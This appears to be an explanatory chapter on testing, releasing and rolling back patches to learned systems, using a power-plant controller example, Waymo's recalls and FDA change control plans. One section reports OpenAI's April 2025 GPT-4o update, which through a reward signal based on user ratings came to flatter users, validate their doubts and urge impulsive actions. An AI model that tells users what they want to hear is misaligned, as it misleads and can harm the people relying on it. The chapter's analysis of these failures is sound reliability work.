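The patched controller must still shut the plant down when a real fault occurs at high demand. Suppose the engineers want to be 95 percent confident that it misses fewer than 1 percent of these faults. If it missed exactly 1 percent, the chance of n random faults in a row without a miss would be 0.99ⁿ. This falls below 5 percent at n = 299, so they need 299 cases with no misses. If the controller misses one, they need 473 cases in total.

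A good patch can fail this test. A controller that misses one fault in 200 meets the target but has a 22 percent chance of getting through 299 cases without a miss. At one miss in 1,000, the chance is still 74 percent. The engineers should aim for a much lower miss rate than the one they want to prove, or plan for a larger test.

The plant has 6 real faults at high demand in every 10,000 hours, so collecting 299 would take about 500,000 hours, or 57 years. The engineers therefore have to build the cases, for instance by adding the signature of a cracked bearing to recordings of healthy busy hours, or by simulating how the damage develops.

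The 1 percent bound then applies to the mixture of faults they built. If 290 of the 299 cases are cracked bearings, the test provides almost no evidence about cooling failures. Running 30 faults ten times each doesn't meet the requirement either, because the controller could handle all 30 and still miss many other kinds of fault.

### Many patches and one test set

Even careful testing leaves some risk, and the risk adds up over a series of patches. Suppose each patch has a 5 percent chance of causing a serious regression that the tests miss. If these chances are independent, the probability that 20 patches cause at least one such regression is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. To keep the total risk at 5 percent over 20 patches, engineers would have to reduce the risk of each to about 0.26 percent.

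The chances are unlikely to be fully independent across patches. If one gap in the test set hides all the regressions, they will tend to occur together, making both a series with none and a series with several more likely. Patches can also interfere with each other, as conflicting rules do, which the calculation leaves out.

Small losses can also add up. If each patch lowers the success rate by 0.3 points, no ordinary test will detect any one of these losses, but 20 patches will lower the rate by 6 points. Engineers can catch this by comparing each new version with a fixed older one as well as with its predecessor.

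Using the same test set for every patch can lead engineers to release one that doesn't help. Suppose they try 20 versions of a patch, none of which helps, and each has a 5 percent chance of looking good by luck. There is a 64 percent chance that at least one will look good and be released.

You et al. report that practitioners distrust repair methods partly because some published ones used part of the test data to make the repair or tune their settings.

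The usual remedy is to divide the cases into three sets. Zahran and colleagues searched for the most harmful date to put in the prompt. They used 32 prompts for the search, another 32 to choose among the dates it found, and 96 for the reported result. Engineers can do the same with patches, but they need to replace any held-back case that has influenced a repair. Earlier fixed failures can't serve as held-back cases because engineers built repairs around them, so passing them shows only that those repairs still work.

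### Training methods that reduce flips

Developers can also try to prevent regressions during training. One method is distillation, in which the new model learns to imitate the old model's outputs as well as to give correct answers. Yan and colleagues developed a version called focal distillation, in which imitation counts six times as much on training examples that the old model got right. The table shows their results from replacing one image classifier with another of the same design. The positive flips follow from the other figures.

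| Training method | New model's error rate | Negative flips | Positive flips | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 30.29% | 6.44% | 6.39% | 12 million |
| Ordinary distillation | 31.12% | 3.90% | 3.02% | 12 million |
| Focal distillation | 30.47% | 2.35% | 2.12% | 12 million |
| Ensembles of 16 networks | 25.98% | 1.70% | 1.79% | 187 million |

Focal distillation removed almost two thirds of the regressions and increased the error rate by only 0.18 points. But it also removed two thirds of the positive flips, because a model that imitates its predecessor keeps many of the predecessor's mistakes. A patch is meant to fix certain failures, so developers should leave those cases out of the imitation. They also have to choose carefully how much weight to give imitation. When Yan and colleagues made it count 21 times as much on the examples the old model got right, the error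 rate rose to 33.55 percent and negative flips to 6.94 percent, both worse than with ordinary training.

Distillation helped less when the task changed. When the new model had to learn 1,000 categories instead of 500, focal distillation only reduced negative flips on the original categories from 8.05 percent to between 7.07 and 7.37 percent.

In the ensemble row, both the old and new systems average the outputs of 16 networks. Averaging evens out the quirks of individual networks, so the two ensembles agree more often than two single networks do. But each prediction takes about 16 times as much computing. *ELODI* (2022) tries to get an ensemble's low flip rate while running only one model. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) tries to preserve the old model's margins, meaning how far it scored the right answer above the others. When a margin shrinks, a small change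 to the model can flip even an answer it used to give confidently.

Developers can also set a limit on the negative flip rate and look for the best model that meets it. According to *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026), Xie and colleagues defined the problem this way in 2021 but replaced the strict limit with a distillation penalty during training. The 2026 paper applies a limit to a model that is learning to decline unanswerable questions about images. Its method adds the option to abstain without changing the model's answers. It sets the threshold for abstaining by checking how many correct answers would be lost on images it hasn't used before.

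If the old model is still available, developers can send some requests back to it. Sheng and Lu tested this by routing the 10 percent of cases with the highest estimated risk to the old model. In one update, this prevented 29 percent of the regressions on HumanEval and raised accuracy by 1.8 points. Other updates showed no clear gain, because the old model also got some cases wrong that the new one would have got right. Sheng and Lu chose the risk signals after seeing the results, so a real deployment would probably do somewhat worse. Developers would also have to keep both models running.

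### What a proof can add

Formal verification can cover every input in a defined range, whereas tests cover only a sample. After training with a replayed fault, the plant's classifier computes 1.2 × vibration − 0.4 × demand and shuts the plant down when the score is positive. Suppose a real fault always has a vibration reading of at least 1, and demand never exceeds 2. The score rises with vibration and falls with demand, so its lowest value in this range is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4. Because this is positive, the classifier is proven to shut the plant down for every fault in the range.

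The proof depends on both assumptions. If demand reaches 4, a fault with vibration 1 scores −0.4 and the plant keeps running. The proof also doesn't cover faults that produce no vibration. Any such proof requires an exact specification of what the system should do, which is possible for a rule like "shut down when vibration is at least 1" but not for a goal like "give helpful advice".

Computing requirements also limit verification. One of the 16 repair methods that You and colleagues compared relies on a verification tool that takes so much computing that they used it to repair only one section of each network.

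For agents built on language models, the difficulty is more basic. Bhardwaj notes that standard tools for verifying systems with random behaviour need an explicit list of states, which nobody can draw up for an agent that reads and writes ordinary language. Engineers can still verify conventional code around the model. If every refund an agent issues has to pass through a function that rejects amounts above 100 dollars, they can prove that no single refund will exceed that limit, whatever the model writes. But they need tests to find out whether the agent refunds the right customers.

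## Releasing, watching and withdrawing a patch

Tests cover only the cases that engineers thought to include, so some regressions appear only in use. Engineers can limit the damage by releasing a patch gradually and making it easy to withdraw. They usually run the patched system alongside the old one first, without using its outputs, then release it to a small share of users, and then to everyone.

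### Running the patch silently

In a silent run, often called shadow mode, the old system stays in control while the patched one receives the same inputs. Engineers only log the patched system's outputs, and they study the cases where the two systems disagree.

Suppose a company owns 14 plants like the one in the example. For a month, or about 10,000 hours in total, it runs the ban on shutdowns at high demand silently in all of them, logging the shutdowns the ban would have blocked but still carrying them out. The log will list about 30. Technicians can inspect the machinery after each one and will find that about 6 were responses to real faults. The engineers learn that the ban is a mistake before it wrecks any machinery.

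Like a replay of old records, a silent run is less informative when the system's actions change what happens next. It shows the first decision that differs, but every later input still comes from a plant that the old controller is running. Suppose another patch makes the controller wait an hour before shutting down if the vibration reading is borderline. In the silent run, the old controller shuts the plant down at once, so the log shows only a one-hour delay, which looks harmless. If the patched controller were running the plant, it would find the reading still borderline an hour later and wait again, perhaps until the bearing failed.

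This problem doesn't arise when one output has no effect on the next input. A network that screens radiotherapy requests doesn't influence which request arrives next, so a silent run can test it almost fully, apart from how staff react to its answers. The outputs of a controller or a chatbot do affect its later inputs, so engineers need a simulator or a limited release to test the effects that a silent run misses.

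### Releasing to a small share of use

In a staged release, some users or machines get the patch while the others keep the old system. Comparing the two groups over the same period keeps engineers from blaming the patch for the effects of something that hit both groups, such as a heatwave. The patched group also has to encounter the conditions the patch is meant for. Engineers can't test a rule for high demand at a plant that is never busy, and they won't learn much about how a self-driving car handles school buses in July, when few are running.

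Staged release is better at catching common, moderate harm than rare, severe harm. If the company tries the shutdown ban in one of its 14 plants for a month, there is a 65 percent chance that no real fault will occur there at high demand. The company would have to try the ban in seven plants to have a 95 percent chance of at least one such fault, and each fault would cost 2 million. Engineers should therefore look for rare dangers in silent runs and constructed tests before any plant depends on the patch.

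Once a rule is live, the system should record every time it fires, along with the inputs, the action the policy selected, the action the rule substituted and what happened afterwards. The engineers can then compare the number of firings with what they expected. If a rule fires three times as often as expected, its condition may be too broad, or the plant may have changed. A rule that never fires may be obsolete or broken.

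The engineers should also decide before release what result will make them withdraw the patch, because people who have spent weeks on a repair can easily explain away the first bad result. If the shutdown ban blocks even one shutdown prompted by a real fault, that should be enough to withdraw it, because one such error is as bad as 40 needless shutdowns. For a minor nuisance, the threshold can be a rate, but it has to allow for chance variation.

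Finally, each patch needs a written record. For the reading ban, one of the possible fixes for the plant's loose sensor, it might look like this:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Owner | The engineer responsible for the vibration sensors |
| Reason | The loose mounting of sensor A caused a needless shutdown |
| Rule | Block shutdowns when sensor A reads 7 or less |
| Expected use | About twice a week |
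| Reason to withdraw it | One blocked shutdown while sensor B reads above 5 |
| Review | After 30 days, or when someone tightens the mounting |

The last entry matters most here because the rule becomes dangerous once a technician tightens the mounting, and without the record the technician cannot know that.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The update was a general improvement, not a repair of an observed failure, so it was not a patch. But OpenAI described in unusual detail why it released the update and how it withdrew it.

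OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

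Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy, and no release evaluation measured it. OpenAI released the update on the basis of the favourable numbers despite the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

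Testing the update on more users would probably not have helped. The test measured whether people liked the answers, and people often like flattery, so a larger sample could have made the wrong conclusion look more certain. A threshold for withdrawing the update would have had the same weakness if it used the same ratings.

The new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI watched early use for two days, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm, an interim patch that worked sooner than a full rollback could. On Monday the company began returning to the earlier model, which took about 24 hours because it wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems.

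OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. This would have been hard to detect in a silent run, because users don't see the new model's replies, and a user who has just been flattered may write a different next message. According to the same account, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so even a release to 1 percent of them would have reached 5 million.

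OpenAI said it would now let problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality block a release, even if the only evidence was a tester's judgement and the user tests looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, introduce a trial phase for volunteers before some releases, and publish the known limitations of small updates. Anthropic similarly promised gradual releases after its length limit for Claude Code caused a regression.

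### Waymo's recalls

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, reports safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator. These reports are called recalls, but Waymo owns the whole fleet and updates its software itself, so no car has to return to a workshop. A recall can come months after the repair. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034*, which covers collisions with gates and chains, is dated May 2025, but every car had received the new software by December 2024.

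The table covers recalls from May 2025 to November 2026.

| Failure | Fix or restriction | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Hitting gates and chains | Software, November to December 2024 | Last listed collision on 11 December 2024, during the rollout |
| Moving off while a school bus was still stopped | Software, November 2025 | More illegal passes |
| Slowing but not stopping for floods on faster roads | Interim restriction, April 2026 | Final remedy still in development in May 2026 |
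| Entering closed freeway lanes | Restrictions and operational changes, April and May 2026; software, June 2026 | Eleven more incidents in October and November, then a halt to freeway driving |
| Responding wrongly to manual traffic control | Software, completed 6 November 2026 | No recurrence reported by the end of November |

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the school-bus failure to a software release in August 2025. The cars already had a feature to keep them from getting in the way of buses and other priority vehicles, and the release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes treated a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking it, and the car drove on while the bus's lights were flashing. This was a regression, but the filing describes the release as a change to the prediction method, not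 a repair, so it doesn't show that a patch caused the failure.

Waymo found the first known case through its monitoring on 22 September. Engineers traced the cause in October, and on 30 October a safety committee decided to release a fix outside the normal schedule. Waymo rolled it out to the fleet in stages between 5 and 17 November. The new software is not supposed to prioritize moving out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus.

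Cars continued to pass school buses. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 24 violations by mid-January 2026, the latest on 12 January. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had been adequate. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that, according to NHTSA, most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo reported the fix complete. Opening an inquiry does not establish that the fix failed, and the later cases may have had another cause. The NTSB is also investigating the January incident.

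Waymo says it has significantly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). But citations are an incomplete measure, since the first case Waymo found did not lead to one.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six cases in April 2026 in which cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of closures. The failure recurred on 18 May, when seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes, either because they failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, updated the software in June and began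 to resume freeway trips on 25 June.

There were 11 more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). Another car briefly used the shoulder to try to overtake police who were slowing traffic. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November, and the company then stopped freeway trips in every market (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The restriction will remain until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*. In late November Waymo was still working on a remedy and reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026).

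The June software may have been too narrow, or the autumn incidents may have had new causes. Either way, the record shows failures that came back, not a fix that broke something else. None of the filings reports a side effect of a fix, but this is weak evidence that there were none, because the filings describe the defect, the events leading to the recall and the remedy, not how the rest of the car's driving changed.

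### Changes approved in advance

NHTSA doesn't approve a car's software updates before release, and mostly acts after something has gone wrong. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises many medical devices before their makers can sell them, and a significant change normally needs another submission, which makes retraining a learned system slow. In December 2022 Congress wrote an alternative into law, the predetermined change control plan, which lets the FDA review certain future changes along with the device.

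The FDA's final guidance on these plans for devices that use AI, from December 2024, asks for three parts:

- **Description of modifications:** The maker lists the specific changes it intends to make. They have to keep the device within its intended use.
- **Modification protocol:** The maker sets out what data it will collect, how it will retrain the system, which tests the new version must pass and how it will release the update.
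- **Impact assessment:** The maker compares the device with and without each change, weighs the benefits and risks, and considers how the changes affect one another.

Suppose a hospital's software looks for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays and raises false alarms on images from a new brand of scanner. A plan could let the maker retrain the software on images from new scanners and release the new version if it still finds at least 95 percent of collapsed lungs in a fixed set of images and does no worse on images from any older scanner. If the new version finds only 93 percent, the maker can't release it under the plan, however many false alarms it prevents. The maker has to set the threshold before it knows the result, just as the plant's engineers should.

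The requirement to consider changes in combination addresses what OpenAI thinks went wrong with GPT-4o, where each change had looked good individually. But a plan covers only changes that the maker foresaw. An urgent repair for an unexpected failure may fall outside it and need a new submission, which can take months. In the meantime, the maker has to decide what to do with the device.

### Releasing now, waiting or switching off

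Engineers who know about a hazard can release an imperfect patch at once, leave the system as it is while they prepare a better patch, or switch off the feature. The best choice depends on how much harm and disruption each option would cause until the better patch is ready.

In one plant, needless shutdowns at high demand cost about 86,000 a month on average. The ban would stop them immediately, but the faults it missed would cost about 864,000 a month. If the engineers need a month to test the narrower rule that also checks both vibration sensors, they should leave the system unpatched during that month. By contrast, the rule against starting machinery with a maintenance hatch open is worth adding the same day.

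They can also switch the controller off only when it is unreliable. Suppose an operator who costs 300 an hour makes the shutdown decisions whenever demand is high, which is about 72 hours a month. The operator then costs about 21,600 a month. If the operator never shuts down a healthy plant, this arrangement is cheaper than leaving the controller in charge as long as the operator misses fewer than 7.5 percent of real faults.

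Waymo's response to flooding was a partial switch-off of this kind. In April 2026 an unoccupied car detected deep water on a road with a 40 mph limit and drove on at reduced speed. That day, Waymo began using weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from places and times with a high risk of such floods (Waymo, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). Such a restriction works when people can recognise the dangerous condition in advance. It is harder to apply to a lane that a road crew closes while the car is on the freeway, which is a good reason to stop freeway trips altogether.

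Authorities in Texas wanted Waymo to stop operating around schools during pick-up and drop-off times until it could ensure its cars would obey the law, but the company kept its cars running, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Waymo's chief safety officer says in the article that its cars have 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. If so, replacing Waymo trips with human-driven ones could cause more injuries overall. But that average covers all of the company's driving, so it is weak evidence of how its cars behave beside a stopped school bus, where they had a known fault. A pause limited to school hours would also have given up only part of the overall safety benefit.

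An interim measure can outlast the emergency, as Google's block on ape labels did. The pressure to finish the repair drops once the visible failure stops, so even a temporary restriction needs an owner and a review date. For the flood recall, NHTSA told Waymo to file an amended report describing the final remedy.
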